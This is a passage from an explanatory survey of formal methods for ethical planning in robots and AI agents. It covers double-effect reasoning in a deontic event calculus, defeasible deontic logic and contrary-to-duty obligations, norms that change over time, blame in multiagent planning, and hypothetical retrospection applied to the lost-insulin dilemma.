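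The group's recent work focuses on uncertainty and on recognising other agents' goals. *Filtering Goals of Necessity-Optimal Agents in Qualitative Possibilistic Recognition via Planning* (Rozek and Bringsjord, 2026) addresses goal recognition. Rozek's doctoral thesis, *Towards automated planning and goal recognition under qualitative uncertainty*, considers agents that can tell which of two outcomes is more likely but can't give probabilities. Another Rensselaer thesis, *Hybrid cognitive robotics+ & explorations therein with the robot peri.2*, combines logic-based algorithms with sub-symbolic processing to make the robot PERI.2 more capable.

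### Double effect with explicit intentions

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's version of double effect applies to one action at a time. Lindner and colleagues treat the goal as the agent's intention, but in DCEC an intention is a separate formula. The difference matters in an example where two self-driving cars each hit a dog to avoid a person. One has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so. Only the car without this intention complies with double effect, although both take the same action.

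A program can therefore apply the test only if it has access to the agent's intentions. This is easy with a planner because its goal is explicit. If only a system's inputs and outputs are available, the program would have to rely on the system's own reports of its intentions.

The two test scenarios are the switch and footbridge cases, with two people in danger instead of five. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give the agent a duty to save both. The prover uses this duty and the agent's knowledge of its situation to derive an intention to save them. The agent has no intention to kill the third person, so pulling the switch and pushing the person both pass the test of intention. Each death counts as −1, and the net benefit must exceed 0.5.

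The cases differ only in whether the harm is a means. To test this, the program removes every formula that mentions anything involved in the harm and checks whether the benefit disappears. In the switch case, the trolley still changes track without the third person, and the two survive. In the footbridge case, nothing stops the trolley without him, so his death counts as a means and pushing him is impermissible.

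This test handles the problem of closeness better than Lindner and colleagues' test does. Because it removes the man along with his death, its result is the same even if "dead" and "on the track" are separate facts. But it goes wrong when the harm and the benefit involve the same person. Removing a dentist's patient also removes the bad tooth, so the pain of pulling it would count as a means to curing her. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that their definition becomes less intuitive when two effects share objects.

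Two of the printed formulas also contain slips. In the test for prohibitions, an extra "not" would make an action fail if the prover could show that it was permitted. The test for means keeps only the formulas that mention the harmed person, when it should remove them. The text makes the intended meaning of both clear.

| | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in the model | 39 | 38 |
| Simulating no action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
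| Simulating the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Testing whether the harm is a means | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Verdict on the action | permissible | impermissible |

Testing for prohibitions and intentions took another 0.57 seconds for the two cases together. The total is about 4.2 seconds for two actions in very small models.

### Stronger and weaker versions

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say a designer can make the principle stricter by extending the period over which the program counts effects, even to infinity, or by requiring every action an agent ever takes in a situation to comply. Their version of DCEC can't express a requirement to comply in every possible situation. They also want the agent to wish that it didn't have to act, but they left this condition out of the formal version because it requires difficult reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different.

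The philosopher Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect is more lenient than the doctrine of double effect, because it allows harm as a means if the agent doesn't intend it. In these simulations, it would permit pushing the man, since pushing fails only the test for means. To reach the usual verdict that pushing is wrong, DCEC would need a further rule that anyone who intends an end also intends the necessary means.

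Govindarajulu and colleagues later added an exception for self-sacrifice, which lets an agent use harm as a means if it knows that only it will suffer. The agent must know this about *itself*, because a robot could know that unit 7 will be crushed without realising that it is unit 7. The simplified logic for which they published their proof method can't yet express this kind of self-knowledge. The new version also requires only that the agent *believe* the action is allowed and does more good than harm, so a misinformed robot could comply while doing great damage.

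### Combinations of actions

Lindner and colleagues criticize Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's account for ignoring that different actions can serve different parts of a goal and that several actions can together cause an effect. They are criticizing the short definition of means for STRIPS plans, which gave the wrong result for Bob's and Alice's tea. The main DCEC definition is different but shares part of this weakness.

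Removing every formula about an object is like deleting all its effects at once. This gives the right answer for the light and the candle but not for the toggle switch. Without the switch, the light stays on, so the presses don't count as a means. Govindarajulu and colleagues' 2019 paper keeps the ban on harmful means without discussing the objection.

### When the prover runs out of time

In DEL, a search may never end. But if there are finitely many worlds, a program can always check whether a formula is true by going through them. In Spectra, even one check can run forever, because first-order logic is undecidable. A complete prover will eventually find a proof if the goal follows from the formulas, but it may never stop if the goal doesn't. Spectra therefore gives each call to the prover a time limit and treats a timeout as failure.

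A timeout's effect on safety depends on how the designer words the rule. If the blood robot may use its horn only when it can prove that the horn is permitted, it stays silent when the prover times out. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test instead passes an action if the prover can't show that it is forbidden. With a time limit, a prohibition that takes too long to prove has no effect, so the same robot could have fewer prohibitions on a slower computer. Their test for intended harm has the same problem.

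*AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021) describes a simulation that uses both approaches. The prover first shows that a person's action is impermissible, then looks for a proof that the doctrine of double effect overrides the ban. If it finds none, the system blocks the action. The system would therefore still block the action if the prover timed out in the second step, but would let the person go ahead if it timed out in the first.

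The main advantage of this approach is that people and programs can inspect the reasoning. According to RAIR Lab's *Automated Cognitive Planning and Plan Recognition*, for each action in a plan, Spectra produces a proof that the agent can carry it out. *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) requires every inference to be machine-checkable, so that an operator doesn't have to trust the prover that found it. But a proof doesn't justify its premises, such as the duty to save two people in the trolley cases. When an action passes because the prover found no prohibition, there is no proof to inspect, so the operator can't tell whether no prohibition exists or the prover missed one.

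The Rensselaer researchers accept undecidability in order to express what people can express. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note that software verification regularly faces the same difficulty and copes with it. But a robot in a corridor often can't wait for an answer the way engineers verifying software usually can.

One compromise is to generate candidate plans with a faster planner and use the prover only to check them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest something similar, a layer that checks existing systems for compliance with double effect. If checking a plan took as long as checking one of the trolley actions, the hospital robot could check its two distinct routes in about four seconds, while all 342 plans on its original list would take 12 minutes.

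## How does a planner deal with exceptions, broken duties and changing rules?

A prover can check whether a plan breaks a rule, but people rarely mean a rule to hold in every case. A rule that a hospital robot must never enter the ward at night needs an exception for emergencies, because without one the robot would wait outside with the defibrillator while a patient's heart had stopped.

Rules can also clash. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which vehicles must stay out of a park but must enter it in an emergency. An ambulance on a call will break one rule or the other.

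Other rules, called contrary-to-duty obligations, take effect when someone breaks a duty. For example, a customer who doesn't pay an invoice within seven days may owe 5% interest. By then, the rule "always pay within seven days" is broken whatever the customer does, so it gives no reason to pay the interest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* lists everyday cases, such as apologising to a friend you have hurt or paying a fine for a late library book. Robots need such duties too, because even a well-designed robot will break some rules when its actions fail or its sensors give wrong readings, as sometimes happens.

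### Chisholm's puzzle

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Its best-known version, standard deontic logic, adds an operator $\mathsf{O}$ ("it ought to be that") to ordinary logic. In 1963, the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that this version can't adequately represent contrary-to-duty obligations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* gives his example in four sentences, with $g$ for "Jones goes to help his neighbours" and $t$ for "he tells them he is coming".

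| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| Jones ought to go. | $\mathsf{O}g$ |
| It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them. | $\mathsf{O}(g \rightarrow t)$ |
| If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. | $\neg g \rightarrow \mathsf{O}\neg t$ |
| He doesn't go. | $\neg g$ |

The sentences are consistent in English, and none follows from the others. But in standard deontic logic, whatever follows from a set of duties is also a duty, so $\mathsf{O}g$ and $\mathsf{O}(g \rightarrow t)$ give $\mathsf{O}t$. Ordinary logic also gives $\mathsf{O}\neg t$ from $\neg g$ and $\neg g \rightarrow \mathsf{O}\neg t$. Jones therefore ought to tell his neighbours and ought not to tell them. An axiom of the logic rules this out, so the four formulas are inconsistent, and a robot that reasoned from them could prove anything.

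Rewriting the formulas doesn't help. If the sentence about not going becomes $\mathsf{O}(\neg g \rightarrow \neg t)$, it follows from $\mathsf{O}g$, but so does $\mathsf{O}(\neg g \rightarrow t)$, so the formulas no longer determine whether Jones should tell his neighbours if he stays at home. If the sentence about going becomes $g \rightarrow \mathsf{O}t$, it follows from $\neg g$ alone, and so does its opposite, $g \rightarrow \mathsf{O}\neg t$.

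The contradiction comes from combining two ways of turning a conditional duty into an unconditional one. Factual detachment does so when the condition is true, and deontic detachment does so when the condition is itself a duty. Each also has problems on its own. One example is the rule "if Smith murders Jones, he ought to do it gently". With factual detachment, Smith has a duty to murder Jones gently if he is going to murder him, even though he could still refrain. With deontic detachment alone, no duty ever follows from a breach, so the rule has no effect even if Smith does murder Jones.

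One compromise allows factual detachment only when the condition is settled, meaning nobody can change it any more. This suits a planner, which has a record of the robot's past actions and can treat all later ones as open.

Attaching a time to each duty doesn't remove the puzzle. Jones would probably phone his neighbours before he set out, so his duty to tell them comes up before he has broken the duty to go. The encyclopedia's supplement, *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox*, describes a version without actions or times, in which a neighbourhood should have no dogs but does. If there are no dogs, there should be no warning signs, and if there are some, there should be signs.

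### Rules that can be overridden

Defeasible deontic logic avoids the contradiction by letting some rules defeat others. A theory in this logic consists of facts, rules and a priority relation that settles which of two conflicting rules wins. *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) distinguishes three kinds of rule:

- The conclusion of a **strict rule** always holds when its conditions do.
- The conclusion of a **defeasible rule** normally holds, but contrary evidence can prevent it.
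- A **defeater** can block another rule's conclusion but can't establish one of its own.

Governatori and colleagues label each defeasible rule with O if it creates an obligation and P if it creates a permission. They also use an operator, $\otimes$, that passes from a broken duty to its substitute. The invoice rule is

$$\mathit{invoice} \Rightarrow_{O} \mathit{pay\ in\ 7\ days} \otimes \mathit{pay\ 5\%\ interest} \otimes \mathit{pay\ 10\%\ interest}.$$

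The customer must pay within seven days. If they don't, they must pay 5% interest, and if they don't do that either, they must pay 10%.

The hospital robot's rules could look like this:

$$r_1: \mathit{night} \Rightarrow_{O} \neg\mathit{enter} \otimes \mathit{report} \qquad r_2: \mathit{emergency} \Rightarrow_{P} \mathit{enter} \qquad r_2 > r_1$$

The robot must stay out of the ward at night. If it enters anyway, it must report this to a nurse. In an emergency it may enter, and this permission takes priority.

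Suppose the robot takes a wrong turn one night and enters the ward when there is no emergency. The facts are *night* and *enter*. To prove a duty, the logic needs a rule that supports it and whose conditions hold. Every opposing rule must either have a condition that doesn't hold or lose to a stronger rule. The derivation has four steps:

1. *Night* is a fact, so $r_1$ supports a duty not to enter.
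2. The only opposing rule is $r_2$, and *emergency* is not a fact, so $r_2$ doesn't apply. The robot has a duty not to enter.
3. *Enter* is a fact, so the robot has broken this duty, and $r_1$ now supports a duty to report.
4. No rule opposes reporting, so the robot has a duty to report.

The conclusions change if there is an emergency, and change again if the designer forgets to give $r_2$ priority.

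| Situation (the robot enters at night) | Duty to stay out? | Explicit permission to enter? | Duty to report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No emergency | yes | no | yes |
| Emergency | no | yes | no |
| Emergency, but no priority between the rules | no | no | no |

In the last row, neither rule can defeat the other, so no conclusion follows from either. Entering is then only *weakly* permitted, meaning that the logic can't prove a prohibition. A *strong* permission requires a rule that grants it. Similarly, without a priority between the ambulance's duty to enter the park and its duty to stay out, neither duty holds, and the driver may enter or stay out. The robot can therefore still act when duties clash, but if a priority is missing, it may have no duty to help the patient.

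The designer also has to choose the right kind of rule for an exception. Suppose drivers may not make a U-turn at traffic lights unless a sign allows it. If the designer writes the exception as an obligation and gives it priority, every driver who sees the sign has to make a U-turn. A permission or a defeater lifts the ban without creating a new duty.

Chisholm's sentences cause no contradiction in this logic. Two rules are enough to express them, "help $\otimes$ do not tell" and "if you help, tell". When Jones doesn't help, he breaks the first rule's duty to help, so he must not tell. The second rule doesn't apply, because its condition, that he helps, is not a fact.

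When a planner applies a chain of duties, it should wait until the deadline for one duty has passed before it looks for a substitute. Under Governatori and colleagues' definition, an agent has broken a duty unless the facts record that the agent has fulfilled it. If a customer must pay an invoice by a deadline or else pay interest, the logic would derive the duty to pay interest on the day the invoice arrives, because the customer hasn't paid yet.

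The chain also affects what counts as compliance. A customer who ends up paying 10% interest has complied with the single chained rule, but would have broken two rules if the designer had written three separate ones. Governatori and colleagues consider the chained version closer to how the law treats such a customer. But a planner that checks only for compliance would then rank paying on time and paying late with 10% interest equally. To rank paying on time higher, it has to compare how far along the chain each plan goes.

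In this logic, the time needed to draw all the conclusions of a theory grows only in proportion to the theory's size, whereas a first-order prover may never finish. But the logic is much less expressive than the deontic cognitive event calculus. Each duty concerns a single fact, and a rule can't create a duty about another duty. Waldner and colleagues have already used rules of this kind as the laws for a simulated robot arm.

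### Ranking plans by the duties they break

Defeasible deontic logic can determine a robot's duties at a given moment, but a planner has to compare whole futures, including some in which the robot breaks a duty. *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus* (Claßen and Delgrande, 2020) uses conditional duties to rank these futures. The duties apply to programs in Golog, a robot-control language based on the situation calculus. A Golog program can leave some choices open for the robot to settle by search.

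A conditional duty $\delta \Rightarrow \gamma$ means that if the agent is committed to doing $\delta$, it ought to do $\gamma$. Claßen and Delgrande give the example of a household robot that ought not to touch an antique vase but, if it has to move the vase, ought to move it gently. In their notation, "gently" is an *aspect* of the action, so the designer doesn't have to foresee every way of moving things when defining "move".

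The ranking works as follows:

1. Put all the rules in set 0.
2. Find the rules whose condition the robot can't carry out without breaking some rule in the current set. These form the next set. Repeat until nothing changes.
3. Give each action the number of the first set whose rules it obeys completely.

Set 0 contains both rules about the vase. The robot can't move the vase without breaking the first rule, so the rule about gentleness also goes into set 1. Set 2 is empty. Leaving the vase alone therefore has rank 0, moving it gently has rank 1, and moving it roughly has rank 2. The robot never has to derive an unconditional duty to move the vase gently, so the problem with Smith's gentle murder doesn't arise.

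The ranking is less convincing for Chisholm's example, in which Claßen and Delgrande have the agent tell the neighbours just before it helps them.

| What the agent does | Rank (0 is best) |
|---|---|
| tells them, then helps | 0 |
| helps without telling them | 1 |
| neither tells them nor helps | 1 |
| tells them, then doesn't help | 2 |

The method ranks an agent that turns up unannounced and helps the same as one that stays at home, because both break a rule in set 0 and obey the only rule in set 1. The ranking doesn't depend on which rule each agent broke.

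Claßen and Delgrande point out that exceptions cause another problem in their own approach. Suppose an agent ought not to eat with its hands but ought to eat pizza with its hands. Eating pizza by hand has rank 1 and eating steak with a fork has rank 0, so the agent ought to avoid pizza. They attribute this to their ranking method, which logicians developed for reasoning about what is normal. The method treats a situation that calls for an exception as abnormal, which counts as bad when the method is applied to duties.

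The method judges a whole plan by adding up the ranks of its steps. Claßen and Delgrande show how to compile this total into the action model as a number that each bad action increases, so a standard planner can minimize it. For duties about order, the compiled model also records what the agent has just done, much as an automaton for a temporal rule does. Because ranks add up, moving the vase gently twice is as bad as moving it roughly once. The method also doesn't cover Golog programs with loops. Claßen and Delgrande prove the compilation correct but report no experiments with it.

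A designer can avoid the ties in Chisholm's example by giving each duty its own weight. In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) have the agent choose the decision with the lowest total weight of broken norms. For example, if returning a library book on time has weight 10 and paying the fine for a late one has weight 4, the totals are 0 for returning it on time, 10 for returning it late and paying, and 14 for returning it late and not paying. Their logic also allows an action to be both obligatory and forbidden without a contradiction. In that case, the agent breaks a norm whatever it does, and the weights determine which choice is less bad.

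Engesser and Ciabattoni's norms can also depend on beliefs. A robot might have a duty to whisper if it believes that the patient is asleep. If its beliefs are wrong, the best decision according to those beliefs may not actually be the best one. Engesser and Ciabattoni identify conditions under which the two decisions coincide, and under which a program can quickly translate the choice into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard optimization problem. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) applies penalties to whole plans. Its planner explains which rules a plan breaks and, among non-compliant plans, selects those with the mildest consequences. Both methods require the designer to decide how many minor breaches equal a major one. A strict ranking of values makes that decision unnecessary.

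### Rules that change while the robot is running

All these methods start from a finished set of rules, but people change their minds. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) gives the example of Karli, who first tells an AI agent not to share her medical records. After she marries, she says it may tell her husband which prescriptions she takes. When she later has children, she says it must share her health conditions with them.

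The agent stores each statement as a *norm frame*, which has three main parts. For the statement about prescriptions, they are:

- **context:** the listener is Karli's husband
- **behaviour:** the agent reveals Karli's prescriptions to him
- **evaluation:** optional (the alternatives are obligatory and impermissible)

Each frame also has a time stamp. The agent never edits or deletes old frames. Whenever it needs to know whether an action is acceptable, it works this out from all the statements so far.

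If the person has neither permitted nor forbidden an action, the agent uses a default. *Prohibitive closure* treats the action as forbidden, which suits medical records. *Permissive closure* treats it as permitted, which suits ordinary acts such as walking or sitting down.

When a permission and a prohibition both cover an action, the permission overrides the prohibition only if it is later and covers no behaviour beyond what the prohibition covers. Otherwise the prohibition applies. The following cases illustrate this rule under prohibitive closure.

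| Karli's statements | Result |
|---|---|
| "Do not share my medical records", then a permission to tell her husband her prescriptions | The agent may tell her husband her prescriptions and nothing else. |
| A duty to share her health conditions with her children, then "Do not share my medical records" | The agent may not share anything, even with her children. |
| A permission to share her medical records and a ban on telling her husband her prescriptions, in either order | The agent may share her records, but may not tell her husband her prescriptions. |
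| A permission to share her medical records and "Do not upset my husband", in either order | The agent may share her records unless this would upset him. |

These rules are cautious. If Karli bans the agent from telling her husband about her prescriptions and later says it may share her records with anyone, the ban still applies. To lift it, she has to give a permission at least as specific as the ban. This protects people who forget an earlier exception, but it could surprise someone who meant the new statement to replace all the old ones.

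Prohibitive closure doesn't prevent every leak. Suppose Karli first lets the agent tell her husband about her prescriptions and then forbids it to share her medical records. If the agent's knowledge base lacks the fact that prescriptions are medical records, it won't recognise that the ban covers them, and the earlier permission will still apply. Olson and colleagues' proofs assume that the agent has all the background knowledge it needs to compare statements.

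Olson and colleagues use the norms in planning by adding permission to a plan's preconditions. They tested this with SocialBot, a dialogue agent on Microsoft Teams. It has a hierarchical planner, which uses ready-made methods to break a task into smaller ones. Suppose a user, Jan, asks what Karli likes. SocialBot looks for a preference Karli has told it about, then tries to prove that Karli permits sharing it with Jan. If it succeeds, it answers. If it has no preference on record, it replies that it doesn't know, and if it has one but can't prove permission, it replies that it can't say.

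When SocialBot replies that it can't say, Jan learns that Karli has told it about something she likes. To keep this private, the robot would have to give the same reply whether or not she had told it, as with the letters about test results.

Olson and colleagues tested SocialBot on 1,536 synthetic dialogues. In each, one user stated two preferences and two norms, and then another user asked a question. In one dialogue, Plato says that he likes juice and soda, forbids SocialBot from sharing his drink preferences with Socrates, and then permits it to share his juice preferences. The permission covers fewer drinks than the ban but more listeners, so neither falls entirely within the other, and the ban applies where they overlap. SocialBot correctly refused to answer when Socrates asked what Plato likes.

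SocialBot answered all 1,536 questions correctly. Olson and colleagues compare this with random guessing among five possible replies, a very low standard. They also wrote the correct answers themselves, so the result is good evidence that the program follows their rules, but it doesn't test whether those rules match what real speakers mean. The only kind of action the dialogues cover is sharing preferences. The method considers only one person's norms at a time, so it can't, for example, weigh Karli's wish for privacy against her husband's wish to know about an infectious disease.

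SocialBot also treats every obligation as a permission. When Karli says that it must share her health conditions with her children, it does not adopt telling them as a goal, and it will tell them only if another part of the system proposes a plan that includes doing so. This also makes contrary-to-duty obligations mostly ineffective. If Karli told it to inform her whenever it had revealed a secret by mistake, it would be allowed to tell her, but nothing would make it do so.

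## How should a plan be judged when chance or other people affect the outcome?

Most of the methods so far compare plans by their traces. A plan has only one trace if each action has a single outcome and nobody else changes the world. But when a child might grab a toy or a patient might suddenly get worse, the same plan has many possible traces, and the robot needs a way to combine them into one judgement of the plan.

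A robot may have an estimate of how often a battery fails, but it often has no probabilities for what people will do. *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (Grandi, Lorini and Parker, 2023) therefore compares plans without using probabilities.

### A robot that shares out toys

In their example, a childcare robot called Rob looks after two children, Adam and Beth. At each step, each of the three can try to move one toy from one person to another. The move succeeds if the first person has the toy and nobody else tries to take it from them at the same moment. Otherwise the toy stays where it is. All three share a ranked value base:

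1. **Subsistence:** each child has at least one toy at the end (one formula for each child).
2. **Property:** nobody ever takes a toy from someone else, although anyone may give away their own.
3. **Equality:** the children have the same number of toys at the end.

If a central planner controls everyone, it can look for a joint plan, which lists the actions of all three. A joint plan has a single trace, so comparing two joint plans is as easy as comparing two plans for one robot, and checking that no better one exists is PSPACE-complete, as before. If Rob starts with two toys, it can give one to each child and satisfy every value. If it has only one, the values conflict, and under the ranking above Rob gives the toy to one child, which satisfies property and half of subsistence. If subsistence and equality swap places in the ranking, Rob keeps the toy, because the children are equal when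 neither has one.

Usually Rob controls only its own actions. Its individual plan leaves the children's actions open, so the trace depends on what they do.

### Best cases and worst cases

An optimistic robot compares plans by their best possible traces, and a pessimistic robot compares them by their worst.

Pessimism doesn't help Rob choose a plan. If Rob has two toys, the worst case is that Adam grabs at each one just as Rob hands it over, so neither toy moves. Both children end up with nothing, and Adam has broken the property rule. This could happen whatever Rob does, so all its plans have the same worst case. A pessimistic Rob therefore has no reason to share the toys, or even to refrain from snatching them back.

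Optimism rules out snatching, because a plan that includes it breaks the property rule in every trace. But an optimistic Rob is indifferent between giving each child a toy and giving both to Adam, since in the best case Adam passes one on to Beth. Grandi and colleagues give another example, in which several agents want a bin emptied. If an agent does nothing, the best case is that another agent empties it, so an optimist has no reason to do the job. If all the agents are optimists, the bin may stay full.

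More generally, an optimistic evaluation ranks all individual plans equally if each is compatible with some best joint plan, and a pessimistic evaluation does so if each is compatible with some worst joint plan.

When pessimism does favour one plan, that plan can be to never act. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, describe a self-driving car at a junction with a second car nearby. At each step, each car either moves or waits, and they collide if both move at once before either has crossed. If avoiding a collision matters more than crossing, a pessimistic car waits forever, because every plan that includes a move could lead to a collision if the other car moves at the same step.

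### Anticipating blame

Grandi and colleagues add two criteria based on responsibility. Before acting, a robot checks whether its plan could make it blameworthy for violating a value:

- It is **actively** blameworthy if its plan guarantees the violation whatever the others do, and the value could have been satisfied under some other joint plan.
- It is **passively** blameworthy if, in some possible trace, the value is violated and the robot could have prevented this by acting differently while everyone else did the same.

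| Plan | Value | Active blame? | Passive blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave the bin | someone empties it | no | yes |
| empty the bin | someone empties it | no | no |
| snatch a toy | property | yes | yes |
| never snatch | property | no | no |
| wait at the junction forever | the car crosses | yes | yes |
| drive straight into the junction | no collision | no | yes |

Unlike optimism, the two criteria give a reason to empty the bin, and unlike pessimism, they give a reason not to snatch toys. They also count against the car that never moves, because waiting guarantees that it won't cross. Parker and colleagues prove that for any single value, a robot always has a plan that avoids active blame.

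But active blame is a lenient standard. A car that drives straight into the junction isn't actively to blame for a collision, because the other car could have stopped. Passive blame covers this case, but a car that follows a fixed sequence of actions can be sure of avoiding it only by never moving. If the designer ranks avoiding passive blame above crossing, the car will again stay where it is.

Passive blame also depends on hindsight. Suppose Rob gives the first toy to Adam, and Adam then grabs at the second one as Rob hands it to Beth. The toy stays with Rob, and Beth has nothing. Rob is passively to blame because Beth would have had a toy if it had served her first, but it would also be passively to blame if it had done nothing. It isn't actively to blame in either case, since Beth could still have ended up with a toy. Neither kind of blame therefore distinguishes sharing from doing nothing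 on subsistence, the most important value. Optimism does distinguish them, because if Rob does nothing, the children can get toys only by breaking the property rule. This supports using blame alongside the other criteria, and Grandi and colleagues don't propose a complete ranking of plans based on blame alone.

All these checks are hard in the worst case. Comparing two plans by their best or worst traces is PSPACE-complete, and so is determining whether a plan could bring active or passive blame. Parker and colleagues found that the check for passive blame is only NP-complete in their version, where the possible traces are no longer than the plan. They also outline how a standard PDDL planner could do this check by running two copies of the world, with everyone except the robot acting identically in both. If the planner finds a case where the robot's plan violates the value in one copy and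 a different plan satisfies it in the other, the robot could be to blame.

### Groups and excuses

Sometimes a group causes harm and no single member seems responsible. Suppose three men push a car off a cliff when two would have been enough. None of them is actively responsible, because one man can't move the car. None is passively responsible either, because the car would still have gone over if he had stopped. Parker and colleagues add contributive responsibility, which applies to anyone who belongs to a group whose actions were enough to cause the outcome but would not have been enough without that person. Each man meets this condition as a member of a pair.

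The extra notion makes no difference to planning. A man deciding whether to push doesn't know whether both of the others will push. If only one does, his push decides the outcome, so he can already anticipate passive responsibility.

Robots that can't communicate can also coordinate by anticipating passive responsibility. If a value is achievable and every agent follows a plan that carries no risk of passive blame for violating it, the agents will satisfy that value. In the bin example, every agent would try to empty the bin. This works only when every agent has such a plan. Rob has none for subsistence, because Adam can always interfere.

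A robot may deserve less blame if it had a good reason for its choice. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024), in *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, consider a robot that cleans a shopping centre while a customer gets in its way. Suppose the robot can start in either of two halls, and the customer might block either one. If the customer blocks the hall the robot picks, the robot is passively responsible for the unfinished work. But it has an excuse, because the customer might have blocked the other hall instead. An excuse is valid if the chosen strategy would have done better than the alternative had other people behaved differently.

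Parker and colleagues prove that these standards match two older ideas from decision theory. A strategy carries no risk of inexcusable blame exactly when no alternative is at least as good in every case and better in some. Minimising passive responsibility without excuses is the same as minimising worst-case regret, the largest gap between what the robot achieves and what it could have achieved with hindsight. At least one strategy always meets both standards.

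In this model, a strategy can respond to what other agents have done, so never moving is no longer justified for the car at the junction. The car could wait until the other car has crossed and then cross itself, which is never worse than staying put and sometimes better. But if both cars use this strategy, they will wait for each other indefinitely.

Parker and colleagues doubt that a robot should always minimise worst-case regret, because another strategy might have slightly greater regret in one unlikely case and much less in most others. Without probabilities, they cannot define "most". Rob has the same difficulty when it considers giving both toys to Adam, because the sensible choice depends on how likely Adam is to share.

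### The lost insulin

When probabilities are available, planners usually represent the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), a set of states and actions with a probability for each state that an action might lead to. The standard solution is the policy with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its outcomes weighted by probability.

Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, object that this forces every moral consideration onto a single scale. If an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries are as bad as one death. Their model, the multi-moral MDP, can include several moral theories, each with its own way of evaluating outcomes. The people who approve the system can rank the theories or leave them equal.

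A planner can compare policies using hypothetical retrospection, a procedure devised by the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson. The planner goes through every possible outcome of a policy and checks whether a person looking back from that point could fault the decision. A bad outcome alone is not enough to fault it. Suppose a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If the research fails, nobody can fault the company for trying, because the attempt was worth the risk. If the company makes the beauty product, critics can fault it for giving up the chance to save lives.

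Under a given moral theory, criticism of an outcome is justified if another policy meets two conditions:

- It has a possible outcome that is better according to the theory.
- It was also the better policy in advance, according to the same theory.

The second condition separates a flawed decision from bad luck. For this reason, *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023), which presents an earlier version for single actions, uses "negative retrospection" instead of "regret".

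The main example is an old ethical dilemma. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to enter her house and take it. His next delivery is two hours away, and he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour without insulin, so his chance of surviving both hours is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If he steals Carla's insulin, both will probably live, but either or both could die.

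Kolker and colleagues judge Hal's options by two theories of equal rank. One is utilitarianism, with each death counting as −10, and the other is an absolute ban on stealing.

| Policy | Outcome | Probability | Utility | Can a utilitarian fault it? | Can a defender of the ban fault it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait | Hal lives | 0.16 | 0 | no | no |
| wait | Hal dies | 0.84 | −10 | yes | no |
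| steal | both live | 0.60 | 0 | no | yes |
| steal | Hal dies | 0.15 | −10 | no | yes |
| steal | Carla dies | 0.15 | −10 | no | yes |
| steal | both die | 0.10 | −20 | no | yes |

The expected utility of stealing is −1.5 − 1.5 − 2 = −5, and that of waiting through both hours is 0.84 × −10 = −8.4. A planner that maximises expected utility would therefore have Hal steal the insulin. But the probability of justified criticism is 1.0 for stealing and 0.84 for waiting, so under hypothetical retrospection Hal should wait. (The formula in the paper counts every criticism separately, which would give 3.0 for stealing, but the worked figures count each outcome once per theory. Hal waits either way.)

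### Why the two methods disagree

The disagreement comes from the ban on stealing, not from looking back. If utilitarianism were the only theory, Hal would steal the insulin under either method, because no other policy has a higher expected utility and so nobody could fault stealing. More generally, hypothetical retrospection with only a utilitarian theory always selects a policy with the highest expected utility.

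When the two theories have equal rank, the ban on stealing has an advantage because it doesn't depend on luck. Stealing is wrong however it turns out, so a defender of the ban can fault every outcome of stealing. A utilitarian can fault waiting only if Hal dies, and he has a 16% chance of surviving. Waiting is preferred only because of that chance. If waiting meant certain death, both policies would score 1.0 and tie.

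The size of the harm doesn't affect these scores. If each death counted as −1,000 instead of −10, the probabilities of criticism would still be 1.0 and 0.84. Expected utility takes size into account, but the designer has to assign a number to stealing. With each death at −10, Hal would wait only if the theft itself counted as worse than −3.4, or about a third of a death.

The ranking of the theories determines whether Hal steals or waits. He waits if the ban ranks first. If utilitarianism ranks first, he steals, because a defender of the ban can't fault an action that the more important theory favours.

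### A longer version of the dilemma

Kolker and colleagues tested their planner on a more detailed version, in which the delivery is 200 minutes away and Hal has a 60% chance of dying in every ten minutes without insulin. He has a 20% chance of being arrested on the way to Carla's house. Once he has taken the insulin, for which he can leave money, Carla has a 10% chance of dying in every ten minutes. One theory considers only Hal's welfare and another only Carla's.

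When these two theories have equal rank, Hal steals the insulin, and the probability of justified criticism is 0.109. Adding an absolute ban on stealing at the same rank raises that probability to 0.237, but Hal still steals, unlike in the simple version.

This is probably because Hal never takes the insulin in most outcomes of the plan, so there is usually no theft to fault. The numbers are consistent with a theft that he completes only if he survives two ten-minute steps and avoids arrest, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.128. Adding this to 0.109 gives 0.237. If he stays at home, he is almost certain to die, and critics can then fault him for not trying. This is a weakness in the method, because a plan to do something wrong attracts less criticism when it is likely to fail.

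The figure of 0.109 also matches Carla's risk of dying after the theft, which is 0.128 × (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Kolker and colleagues attribute the figure to outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway. But their second condition rules out that criticism, since no other policy gave Hal a better chance of surviving.

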